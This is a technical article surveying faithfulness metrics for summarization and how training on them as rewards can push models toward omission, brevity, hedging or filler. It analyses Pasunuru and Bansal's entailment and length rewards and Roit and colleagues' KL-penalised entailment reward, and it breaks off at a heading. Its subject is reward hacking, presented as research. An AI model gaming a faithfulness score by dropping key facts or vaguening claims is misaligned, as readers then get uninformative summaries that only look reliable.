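# Omission, Brevity and Hedging under Faithfulness Rewards for Generated Text

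## What a faithfulness score checks and what it ignores

Automatic summarization condenses a document into a short text that conveys its main content. Language models now do much of this work, and they write fluently, but some of what they write has no support in the document. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve methods for catching such errors, gives the example of a summary that said an American activist had died at 87, when the news report it summarized gave her age as 92. Researchers call a summary *faithful* when its source supports everything it asserts. They have built programs that check a summary against its source and return a faithfulness score, which developers use to compare systems and to train them.

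The score covers only what the summary contains, so a summary can score perfectly even if it omits the main finding or states it too vaguely to be useful. A model trained with this score as a reward can therefore raise it by writing less or by making less definite claims.

Faithfulness differs from *factuality*, which means truth judged against outside evidence such as an encyclopedia or a web search. If a newspaper gets a date wrong, a faithful summary repeats the wrong date. Scores for the two properties use different evidence, but they are calculated in mostly the same way, and both ignore what the text leaves out.

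### Scoring a whole text by entailment

One family of scorers uses entailment. A source *entails* a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. "The mayor resigned on Tuesday" entails "The mayor resigned", but it does not entail "The mayor resigned over the budget", even if that is likely. An entailment model is a classifier trained on human-labeled pairs of texts to recognize this relation. It takes the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and returns the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. The people who label the pairs apply a looser standard than logic does, roughly whether a reasonable reader of the premise would infer the hypothesis.

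*TRUE* tested a large entailment model on whole summaries and other texts and found it among the best methods, with an average score of 81.5. On this scale, 50 is guesswork and 100 means that every consistent text ranks above every inconsistent one. SummaC scored almost as well, at 81.4. It splits the source and summary into sentences, finds the source sentence that best supports each summary sentence, and averages the results, so one false sentence in ten lowers the score by about a tenth. A whole-text check should fail the entire summary for that sentence, but *TRUE* found that even the best methods, including whole-text entailment, could miss a small error in an otherwise correct text. Sentence-level scoring is still used in *Faithful by Design* (2026), which scored 1,800 machine-written summaries of clinical trials by the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

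### Extracting claims and checking each one

A sentence is still a coarse unit. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, examined biographies by the ChatGPT of that time, they counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence on average, and in 40% of sentences some of these had support and others did not. Their method, also called FActScore, therefore works on *claims*, short statements that each hold one piece of information. A language model first splits the text into claims. A second step checks each claim against a knowledge source, which in their experiments was Wikipedia. The score is the *precision* of the text:

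precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The human-checked figure was 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Every claim has equal weight, so a person's birthplace counts as much as the discovery that made them famous. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, also weights claims equally.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that precision ignores *recall*, or coverage, the share of the important facts that a text includes. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision. It covers how Mary lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen.

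*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces VeriScore, a metric for a wider range of writing, and makes two changes. The extractor keeps only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, skipping advice, opinion and fiction, and a language model checks each claim against Google search results. VeriScore also approximates recall. Nobody can list every fact that an answer to an open question should contain, so the method sets a target K, the median number of claims in various models' answers to questions of the same kind. An answer with S supported claims gets a recall of S/K, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low when either is low. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same construction with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

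This kind of recall only checks whether an answer contains K true facts, so K trivial facts score as well as K important ones. Measuring omission properly requires knowing what the text should have contained, and *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) observes that omissions are hard to find by reading the output alone because they are absent from it. Its method instead edits the source and measures how much the edit changes the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. If removing a fact from the source makes little difference, the summary probably does not depend on that fact. On 80 matched pairs of covered and omitted content, this method separated the two with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the text reached 0.64.

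### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a number, the *reward*, for each output it produces, and training adjusts the model slightly to make high-reward outputs more likely. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) derives the reward from an entailment score. The summarizer writes a summary of a news article, and an entailment model estimates the probability that the article entails the summary. The logarithm of that probability is the reward, which the training algorithm uses to update the summarizer. This method needs no human-written summaries for comparison. A second term, the KL penalty, keeps the summarizer close to its starting point.

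Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both judge the quality of a text. Researchers in translation and summarization were training on their evaluation metrics well before current chatbots. But a flaw that makes a metric misrank some systems does more harm in a reward, because it steers every training update towards texts that exploit it. This may result in *reward hacking*, where the reward rises in a way that does not serve its purpose. Roit and colleagues warned that, in their own method, a reward based on entailment alone could lead to less informative summaries.

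### Why weaker statements are safer

Weakening a statement can raise a faithfulness score but never lower it, because a source that entails a statement also entails any weaker statement that follows from it. Suppose a source reports, "The company cut 400 jobs at its Leeds plant in March." A summarizer can drop a detail ("The company cut 400 jobs at its Leeds plant"), use a broader term ("The company cut jobs"), or add a hedge ("The company may have cut jobs"), and the source will still support the result. If a draft gave the wrong month, leaving out the month would turn an unsupported statement into a supported one.

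Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, formalize this idea. Write *y\** for the reference text and *y* for the model's output. The output is correct when *y\** entails *y*. Let E(*y*) be the set of all statements that entail *y*, so that *y* is correct exactly when *y\** belongs to E(*y*). A less specific output has a larger set, which is more likely to contain *y\**. In their example, the full answer to where Abraham Lincoln was born is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Kentucky" is correct wherever in the state the farm was, and "the United States" is safer still. The least specific output is the empty one, which every text entails. Their proof relies on this because it guarantees that some safe output always exists.

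Mohri and Hashimoto's system makes GPT-4's answers more reliable by scoring each claim for certainty and removing the least certain ones. It sets the cut-off from a small number of human-checked examples. On the FActScore biographies, this could raise the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80%, and the system kept most of the claims across their tasks. A summarizer trained on a faithfulness reward can also learn to remove claims, but without a cut-off to limit how many it removes.

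A statement can be safe without being empty. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes an evaluation prompt instructing a language model to judge single sentences strictly and to label a bare connective such as "In summary," as faithful. This is sensible for evaluation, since the connective contains no error, but as a reward it would give credit for words that carry no information.

Deleting words does not always weaken a sentence. For example, "No patient under 40 improved" becomes a stronger statement without "under 40". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 machine-written summaries with the original scientific texts and found that most of the ten models tested tended to broaden the conclusions, turning a finding about a particular sample into one about people in general. Three of the models did this in 26 to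 73% of cases. An accurate entailment check should penalize such omissions, since the source no longer supports the sentence.

A vague claim can also fail when checked against web search results. Human annotators for Song and colleagues could not settle a claim that a systematic review on nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, because the claim did not identify the review. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported. This is less of a problem when the checker is given the one relevant document.

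Hedging is the least certain of the three moves to help a model's score. On a plain logical reading, anything true is also possible, so adding "may" to a true claim keeps it true. A human reader may still object that "may have cut jobs" suggests doubt where the source had none. The effect also depends on the claim extractor. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that FActScore-style splitting often weakens a sentence's markers of possibility and source, so "may have cut jobs" could reach the checker as "cut jobs", and the hedge would then have no effect on the score.

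### A worked example

Suppose a source has 10 key facts and we compare three summaries of it. Summary 1 makes 8 claims, of which 7 are key facts from the source and one is wrong. Summary 2 makes 2 claims, both key facts from the source. Summary 3 reads, in full, "The article discusses recent events."

| | Claims | Supported claims | Key facts covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
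| Summary 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 of 10 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Summary 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Summary 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most readers would want Summary 1, preferably with its error fixed. But precision ranks it last, and so does a strict whole-text check, which fails it for its one wrong claim. Both give Summaries 2 and 3 the same score.

The last row assumes that the extractor treats "The article discusses recent events" as a claim. If it finds no claim there, precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The same happens with an empty text or an *abstention* such as "I don't know". FActScore leaves abstentions out of its average, while VeriScore gives a text without supported claims a zero. Training also requires a defined reward, so *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of supported claims by the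 total number of claims plus one. An answer without claims then gets 0, one correct claim gets 0.5, and fifty correct claims get 0.98, so the formula also slightly favors longer answers.

Real systems can show the pattern in the table without being trained on the score. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked models to explain tactical decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data yield a complete list of the facts that a good explanation should cover. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading systems, at 0.89, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.82, covered 84% of the facts, and had the highest F1. The result depends on language. In English, grok-4.3 covered 84% of the facts and had the best F1 of the six. Santillana shows that precision can rank systems badly, but not whether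 training on precision makes a model leave things out.

### Two different incentives to write less

Whole-text scores and average precision both seem to favour short texts. Discussions often merge the two effects, although the arithmetic behind them is different.

A whole-text check passes a summary only if every claim in it is right. If each claim is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a summary with two claims passes with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and one with eight passes with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Each added claim multiplies the chance of passing by 0.9, even if it is as reliable as the rest. With a logarithmic reward like that of Roit and colleagues, and an entailment probability that falls at the same rate, each claim lowers the reward by about 0.105, whether it is the first or the twentieth.

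Average precision, by contrast, does not depend on length itself. If each claim has a 0.9 probability of being supported, the expected score is 0.9 whether the text makes two claims or eighty. Removing a claim raises the expected score only if that claim is less likely to be supported than the average of the others. For example, if seven claims each have a probability of 0.95 and an eighth has 0.55, the expected score is 0.9. Removing the eighth claim raises it to 0.95, and removing more claims does not raise it further.

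Because real claims are never all equally certain, a model can keep cutting the least certain one until only the surest is left. To do this, it must be able to tell its surer claims from its shakier ones. Under a whole-text check it doesn't need this skill, because cutting any uncertain claim helps.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions on biographies by GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They marked each claim as right or wrong in order of appearance and checked whether errors were correlated. The correlation was weak between neighbouring claims, at about 0.1, and practically zero between claims further apart. When they planted a false birth date in the opening sentence, the precision of the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Treating errors as independent is therefore a fair approximation, at least for this model and this kind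 of text.

Claims later in a long text tend to be less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies of 100 words, precision was about 94.5%, compared with 90.5% for 500 words. They attribute the decline to the model running out of well-learned facts and adding details in which it has lower confidence. If claims are spread evenly over the words, and the longer biography begins with much the same material as the shorter one, precision in the extra 400 words is about 89.5%. The shorter biography has higher average precision only because these later claims are less accurate. Cutting the text from 500 words to 100 would raise precision by four points, but most of the claims removed would have been true.

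### Omission, brevity, vagueness and filler

Four behaviours can raise a faithfulness score or accompany its rise, and they are easy to run together.

*Omission* means leaving out something important that the source contains. It includes truncation, where the text stops before it reaches the important material. Recall measures omission, but only if someone has listed what is important.

*Brevity* means only using fewer words. A summary's length does not determine whether it omits something important, such as the main point.

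*Vagueness or hedging* means replacing a specific statement with a weaker one, by choosing a broader term, adding "may" or "possibly", or offering alternatives. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) describes a hedge as wording that expresses low commitment to a claim, and its examples include ordinary wording such as "often", "approximately" and "up to". A vague text can be long and touch on every topic in the source, so a lenient measure of coverage may miss the lost detail.

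*Filler* is safe text that adds length but no useful information, such as obvious remarks, repetitions and true statements beside the point. The extractor sometimes produces filler on its own. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *CORE* how a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins can yield four nested claims, from "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" down to "was a pilot". If the most specific claim is true, so are the other three, and a single fact counts four times.

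Filler raises a score based on average precision, but not one that checks whether the whole text is correct. If a text makes eight claims that each have a 0.9 probability of being true, adding eight that are certain to be true raises the expected average from 0.9 to 0.95, but the chance that every claim is true stays at 0.43. Vagueness raises both scores because it makes individual claims more likely to be true. The form of the reward should therefore have a good deal of influence on which of the four behaviours a model learns.

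### When a shorter text is simply better

A drop in length after training is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Deleting the one wrong claim from Summary 1 makes it shorter and raises its precision to 1, while its recall stays at 0.7. Summary 2 is also shorter and has a precision of 1, but it has lost five key facts. Length falls and the faithfulness score rises in both cases, so only a count of the key facts can distinguish them.

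Correcting errors often shortens a text harmlessly. Chen and colleagues note that more factual answers tend to be shorter because the false statements have been removed. A model can lengthen an answer by making things up, so they distinguish length from *detail level*, the number of supported claims in a text. Readers may also prefer the shorter version. In the experiment by Roit and colleagues, the summarizer with the weaker KL penalty wrote summaries of about 18 words, compared with 22 for the ordinary supervised model. Human raters judged 78% of the shorter summaries salient, meaning that they conveyed the important information, and 62% of the longer ones.

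## An entailment reward with a length factor and a saliency reward (2018)

Researchers recognized early that an entailment reward might favor very short text. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained a news summarizer on such a reward and countered this risk in two ways. They multiplied the entailment score by the summary's length relative to that of a human-written summary, and they added a second reward for including important words.

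They started with a supervised model that writes a summary word by word and can copy words from the article, like the one See, Liu and Manning (2017) describe in *Get To The Point*. They trained it on 287,226 news articles from the larger CNN/Daily Mail collection, each with human-written highlights that serve as the *reference summary*. The highlights average 56 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 781 for the articles.

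The entailment reward grew out of earlier work on video captions. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) used a reward for word overlap with human captions, and found that it could be high even when a caption had one badly wrong word. A caption that put a whale instead of a woman in a swimming pool scored 192.5 for overlap, although an entailment model gave it a probability of only 0.02. They therefore subtracted a fixed penalty from the overlap score whenever the entailment probability fell below 0.33. Entailment could only lower a caption's score, so a short, safe caption still needed overlap to score well. The 2018 system made entailment a separate reward, which removed the need to tune a penalty but let short, safe sentences earn a high reward without scoring well on overlap.

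### The reference summary as premise

A classifier estimates the probability that the reference summary entails each sentence of the generated summary. Pasunuru and Bansal base their Entail reward on the average of these probabilities.

The entailment reward checks faithfulness against the reference instead of the article, on the grounds that if the article entails the reference and the reference entails a sentence, the article entails that sentence too. The reference is also much shorter. Using the full article as the premise gave worse results, most likely because entailment classifiers had not seen such long premises in training.

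The argument does not work in reverse. Suppose the reference in the earlier example, where a Leeds plant cut 400 jobs in March, leaves out the month. Summaries that add "in March" (correct) or "in May" (wrong) both go beyond the reference, so an accurate classifier would score both lower. This must happen often, because articles in the dataset average 39 sentences and, as See and colleagues note, there are many equally valid ways to choose three or four highlights.

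Entail is therefore closer to precision against one person's selection of facts than to faithfulness. One advantage is that true but irrelevant details receive little reward. But because the score is an average, a summary does not have to cover the selection, and a summary with one well-supported sentence can score as high as a summary with four.

The assumption that the article entails the reference is also doubtful. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles for consistency with the article, on a scale from 1 to 5. The references averaged 4.47, lower than all but three of the systems tested. Many references contained links or teasers for other articles, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. A summarizer that reproduced an unsupported statement from a reference would earn credit for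 it.

### The length factor

Pasunuru and Bansal added the length factor to stop very short sentences from getting misleadingly high entailment scores. The problem is partly logical, since a shorter sentence often makes a weaker claim, which is easier to entail. The classifier's training data probably made the problem worse.

One of the two training datasets, SNLI, pairs photo captions with sentences by crowd workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the true sentences tended to be short and generic, with words such as "animal" in place of "dog". About half of all sentences with five tokens or fewer were entailed. A simple classifier that never saw the captions labeled 67% of the sentences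 correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The type of classifier used for Entail got 92.4% right on the examples that the simple classifier had labeled correctly and 69.4% on the others. A short, generic sentence could therefore score well partly because of its form, whether or not the reference supported it. Length was a weaker clue in the second dataset, MultiNLI.

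The full reward, as printed, is:

Entail = average entailment probability × (tokens in generated summary ÷ tokens in reference summary)

The table applies this formula to three invented summaries with a 60-token reference. The last column shows the result if the length factor were capped at 1.

| Generated tokens | Average entailment | Length factor | Reward as printed | Reward with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
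| 12 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 120 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The length factor removes the advantage of the 12-token summary. But it has no upper limit, so the 120-token summary gets the highest reward despite having the weakest support. That exact case could not occur in training because the decoder, which writes the summary, ran for only 100 steps. A 100-token summary with an average entailment of 0.50 would still score 0.83 and beat the 60-token one.

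The reason becomes clearer if all sentences have the same length. Let a summary have *n* sentences of *l* tokens each, with entailment probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and let the reference have *R* tokens. Then:

Entail = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* × *nl*/*R* = (*l*/*R*) × (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)

The number of sentences cancels out, so the average becomes a sum. With 15-token sentences and a 60-token reference, a sentence with an entailment probability of 0.95 adds about 0.24 to the reward, and one with a probability of 0.10 still adds 0.025. Because an unsupported sentence never lowers the reward, the length factor replaces the incentive to write too little with an incentive to write too much.

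Pasunuru and Bansal added the length factor out of concern about short sentences, but it counts tokens in the whole summary. A summary of ten vague sentences with six tokens each has 60 tokens, so the factor does not reduce its reward.

### Rewarding important words

The second counterweight, ROUGESal, modifies ROUGE-L, a standard measure of the words that a generated summary and a reference share in the same order. ROUGE-L divides the number of matching words by the length of the generated summary to get precision and by the length of the reference to get recall, then combines the two. It weights every word equally, so in a summary of a news story about a resignation, "the" counts as much as the name of the person who resigned.

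ROUGESal gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 and uses sums of weights in place of word counts. The weights come from a classifier trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which people marked the words that answer each question. These answers average 3.2 words, and Pasunuru and Bansal treat them as examples of important information. The classifier is given only the sentence, not the question, and estimates how likely each word is to belong to an answer. It was only 16.87% accurate at identifying the marked answers. Some of this inaccuracy is unavoidable, since a sentence can answer many questions.

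Suppose the reference is "Police arrested 12 men in Leeds", and the classifier gives "12" and "Leeds" a weight of 0.4 each and the other four words 0.05 each. The summary "Police arrested men" matches three of the six words, for an ordinary recall of 0.5. Its weighted recall is only 0.15, because it leaves out the number and the place. ROUGESal can therefore penalize vagueness that an entailment score would not. It is less effective against padding, because extra words lower precision in proportion to their weights, and a string of unimportant words lowers it only slightly.

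### Training on one reward at a time

Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between the two rewards, using one for one mini-batch (a small group of training examples) and the other for the next. This avoided having to choose weights for adding together scores on different scales. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling from its word probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. The update made the sampled summary more likely if its reward was higher than the other summary's, and less likely if it was lower.

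Alternation puts a very short summary at a disadvantage in every mini-batch, through the length factor in one and recall in the next. It does not entirely remove the problem of scale, since the size of an update depends on the difference between the two rewards.

Two further choices limited how far the model could drift. Each update included some of the ordinary supervised loss, which trains the model to predict the reference word by word and helps keep the text readable. The reinforcement learning stage used only 5,000 examples, less than 2% of the training data.

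### Results

Pasunuru and Bansal compared several reward combinations on CNN/Daily Mail. METEOR, the second measure below, also compares a summary with the reference but counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

| Training | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entail | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGESal | 37.00 | 19.84 |
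| ROUGE-L reward and Entail | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 37.10 | 20.02 |

The combination of ROUGESal and Entail improved ROUGE-L by about one point over the baseline, but ROUGESal alone produced nearly all of that gain. The combination had a larger advantage on DUC-2002, a set of 567 news documents that the model had not trained on. Its ROUGE-L there was 35.52, compared with 32.19 for the baseline and 32.72 for the model trained on ROUGE-L alone.

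In tests of the individual rewards, ROUGESal raised the share of the reference's important words that appeared in the summary from 28.00% to 30.86%. The classifier that supplied the reward also decided which words were important, so this test is not independent of the reward. In a second test, the share of answers to fill-in-the-blank questions about the articles that appeared in the summary rose from 59.36% to 64.66%. This is better evidence that the model included more key information, although longer summaries would also tend to raise both figures.

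Entail raised the average entailment score from 27.21% to 28.98%. Training on ROUGE-L, which doesn't check entailment, had already raised it to 28.23%, so the additional gain was small. These scores are all low, probably more because the premise was the reference summary than because errors were widespread. See and colleagues' system scored 27.33% against the reference, but experts in Fabbri and colleagues' comparison rated it 4.65 out of 5 for consistency with the article.

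In a human evaluation of 100 examples, crowd workers preferred the combined system to that of See and colleagues for relevance by 55 to 34, and judged the other 11 equal. For readability, they preferred it by 54 to 33. Relevance covered correctness and lack of repetition as well as important content, and the result does not separate them. The evaluation also compared two separate systems, not the same system with and without the new rewards. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between crowd and expert ratings of summaries, but on these two systems their experts agreed with the crowd, rating Pasunuru and Bansal's 3.83 for relevance and See and colleagues' 3.55.

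### The missing test of length

Pasunuru and Bansal did not measure the effect of the length factor. Their appendix contains no output lengths and no run without the factor. The effect cannot be inferred from ROUGE scores, because summaries of very different lengths can have similar scores. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found two summarizers with very similar scores on one version of ROUGE, although one wrote summaries about 40% longer than the other's.

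The METEOR results are weak evidence that Entail made summaries longer. Entail alone gave the highest METEOR score in the table but only a small gain in ROUGE-L. METEOR weights recall more than precision, which favors longer texts. Among the systems Fabbri and colleagues compared, the one with the longest summaries, at about 115 tokens, also had the highest METEOR score. However, better choice of content could produce the same pattern.

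Fabbri and colleagues later measured the length of summaries from Pasunuru and Bansal's system, but did not say which combination of rewards the system was trained with. The summaries averaged 66.6 tokens, compared with 63.5 for See and colleagues' system and about 55 for the references. They had not collapsed into a few safe words, but the supervised loss, the short training run and the overlap reward could each have prevented that without the length factor. At 66.6 tokens, the factor would also usually be above 1, where it rewards extra length instead of penalizing brevity.

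### What later systems kept

Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020), in *DORB*, kept the reference-based entailment reward for a system that turns database records into text. They replaced fixed alternation between rewards with an algorithm that chooses the next reward based on how much earlier choices improved performance on held-out data. Human raters gave the better of its two versions 4.81 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.68 for fixed alternation. Some reported entailment scores are above 100, as high as 100.21, which is impossible for a probability expressed as a percentage. An uncapped length factor would explain this, but the paper describes the score only as a probability.

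Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, also trained on several rewards but did not compare summaries with a reference. Their reward model scores consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency, and one version of the method always uses whichever score is currently lowest as the reward, so making summaries more consistent earns little while their relevance is poor. Roit and colleagues kept entailment as the main reward but used the article as the premise and a KL penalty instead of a length factor.

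## Entailment feedback on news summaries and the KL penalty (2023)

Roit and colleagues used no length factor or saliency reward, so they relied on the KL penalty to preserve the qualities besides faithfulness that make a summary useful, including detail. Their experiments are still the fullest study of an entailment reward in summarization, although the models are old. They all belong to T5, an early family of Google language models, and the largest has 11 billion parameters.

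Most of the experiments use XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles. Each reference summary is an article's opening sentence, and the source is the rest of the article. The opening sentence often contains facts that the rest does not repeat, and Roit and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 20% of the references follow from their source. A model that imitates these references learns to include plausible names, ages and places whether or not the source contains them.

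### The reward

Roit and colleagues start with a T5 model trained to imitate the reference summaries, and call this the anchor model. They then train a copy of it with the logarithmic entailment reward described earlier, using a classifier from the *TRUE* comparison. The classifier needs complete sentences, so only the last token receives this reward, and every earlier token receives zero.

A second term compares the model in training with the anchor model:

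reward for a token = (1 − α) × log(entailment probability) + α × log(π₀/π)

The entailment part is zero except at the last token. π₀ and π are the probabilities that the anchor model and the trained model, respectively, give to the token. If the trained model is twice as likely as the anchor model to write a token, the second term is α × log(1/2), a deduction of about 0.14 at α = 0.2. On average, the deductions for a summary add up to α times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger α therefore keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. Neither term measures the summary's length or how much of the article it covers.

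### What the KL penalty does

To see the effect of α, we can work out which model would earn the highest expected reward. Write *e*(*y*) for the entailment probability of a whole summary *y*, π₀(*y*) for the anchor model's probability of writing it, and π(*y*) for the trained model's. The expected reward, with a sum over all possible summaries, is:

J = Σ π(*y*) × [(1 − α) log *e*(*y*) + α log(π₀(*y*)/π(*y*))]

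Let *k* = (1 − α)/α. Taking α outside the sum and combining the logarithms gives:

J = α Σ π(*y*) log[π₀(*y*) × *e*(*y*)^*k* / π(*y*)]

Now define a new distribution π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × *e*(*y*)^*k* / Z, where Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. The expected reward becomes:

J = α log Z − α × KL(π, π\*)

Z does not depend on the trained model, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π\*. It gives each summary a probability proportional to the anchor model's probability times the entailment probability raised to the power *k*, where *k* is 4 at α = 0.2 and 9 at α = 0.1.

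Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived the general rule, which multiplies each text's starting probability by exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof. Here β is α/(1 − α) and the reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability *e*(*y*), so the multiplier is *e*(*y*)^*k*, where *k* = 1/β. This is equivalent to sampling summaries from the anchor model and keeping only those that pass an entailment test *k* times in a row, each time with probability *e*(*y*). A summary has to pass once at α = 0.5 and nine times at α = 0.1.

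Suppose that, for one article, the anchor model writes a detailed summary 80% of the time and a terse one 20% of the time. The detailed summary has an entailment probability of 0.60, and the terse one has 0.95. The table shows how often the best model would write each.

| α | Exponent *k* | Detailed summary | Terse summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | – | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 72% | 28% |
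| 0.3 | 2.33 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6% | 94% |

The terse summary overtakes the detailed one at an α of about 0.25. Below that, fairly small changes in α have large effects because α determines an exponent.

The penalty discourages omitting a detail only to the extent that the anchor model already tended to include it. Suppose a detail multiplies the entailment probability by 0.9, like each added claim in the earlier calculation of a whole-text score. The best model will include it more often than not only if the anchor model includes it more than 60% of the time at α = 0.2, or more than 72% of the time at α = 0.1. For a doubtful detail that multiplies the probability by 0.6, the thresholds are 89% and 99%. This is a sensible way to treat doubtful details, but the thresholds do not depend on a detail's importance. A death toll and a street name get the same treatment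 if they are equally uncertain and equally common in the anchor model's summaries.

These figures describe an ideal that training only approaches. Nobody can calculate Z for real summaries, since it is a sum over every possible text, and Roit and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps rather than until the model stopped changing. The formula still predicts the direction of the change and what happens without a penalty. As α approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and the anchor model's probabilities stop mattering. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best model would then write only the text with the highest reward, even if many others were nearly as good.

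Researchers choose α by trying different values. Roit and colleagues ran 24 training runs for the 11-billion-parameter model, with α between 0.1 and 0.8, which took 1,088 days of processor time on Google's AI chips. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs less computation. It combines the word probabilities of the starting model and one trained model during text generation to approximate a model trained with a stronger or weaker penalty.

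A weak penalty can lead to copying as well as omission. In one example, Liu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a proposal as ordinary prose, without adding anything. With a very strong penalty, the model still invented arguments. With a moderate one, it rewrote the list correctly. With a weak one, it copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. Copying is as safe as omission under a faithfulness reward, and it may have been easier to learn in this task because the source was already about as short as the answer.

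### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues report two versions of their 11-billion-parameter summarizer, one with a weak KL penalty (α = 0.1) and one with a strong penalty (α = 0.2). They compared these with the anchor model and with two simpler methods that use the same classifier. The first method removed the 40% of training examples whose reference summary the classifier rejected. The second kept every example, labeled each as entailed or not, and asked the trained model for entailed summaries.

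| Model | Entailed summaries | Q² | ROUGE-L | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 63.9% | 41.1 | 37.6 | 21.7 |
| Filtered training data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 36.2 | 20.7 |
| Labeled training data | 71.6% | 43.3 | 37.6 | 20.9 |
| Strong penalty | 83.2% | 48.4 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Weak penalty | 94.7% | 54.8 | 34.8 | 17.7 |

The classifier that supplied the reward also produced the entailment figures, so some increase was almost certain. Q² is a better check. It generates questions about a summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. The Q² score rose by nearly 14 points under the weak penalty, so the improvement extended beyond the classifier's scores.

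Summaries averaged four tokens (18%) shorter than the anchor model's under the weak penalty and about 7% shorter under the strong penalty. The models did not make up for this by copying long passages. A measure close to the average length of a copied stretch rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 tokens. The share of a summary's words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75% under the weak penalty, as one would expect if the model had stopped inventing names and numbers.

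Roit and colleagues changed both α and the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, so the difference between the two versions is not due to α alone. The temperature was 1 for the weak penalty and 0.3 for the strong one. In a wider set of runs, a higher temperature gave more entailment at the same α, and a lower one kept summaries closer to the usual length, so the weaker penalty and the higher temperature pushed the results in the same direction. Summaries in these runs also got shorter as the penalty weakened, so α had an effect of its own. Roit and colleagues attribute the shortening to the model learning to mention fewer details to avoid inconsistencies. But the table does not show how much of the difference between 20.1 and 17.7 tokens is due to α.

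The comparison with the anchor model has a similar weakness. The anchor model used beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and extends the most promising ones, while the reinforcement-trained models used sampling. Changing the decoding method can alter summary length even without further training. The automatic results also come from a single run of each model.

The reward shortened summaries much less when the starting model was already faithful. Roit and colleagues repeated the experiment on TL;DR, a collection of 120,000 Reddit posts with short summaries. The anchor model's summaries there were 94.1% entailed. Training with the weak penalty raised this to 99.4% and reduced length by 4%, from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. The same model, applied to the CNN/Daily Mail articles without further training, shortened its summaries by about 7%. The pattern fits better with a model that mostly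 removes details its source does not support, and training on XSum had led the model to write many of those. A reward that simply favored brevity would be expected to shorten summaries more in these tests, where there was more text to cut.

Longer summaries can also be faithful. On the same Reddit posts, the system from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose reward model learned from people's choices between summaries, averaged 37.1 tokens per summary, about nine more than the anchor model. The source posts entailed 94.6% of its summaries, a slightly higher share than the anchor model's.

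### Which details disappeared

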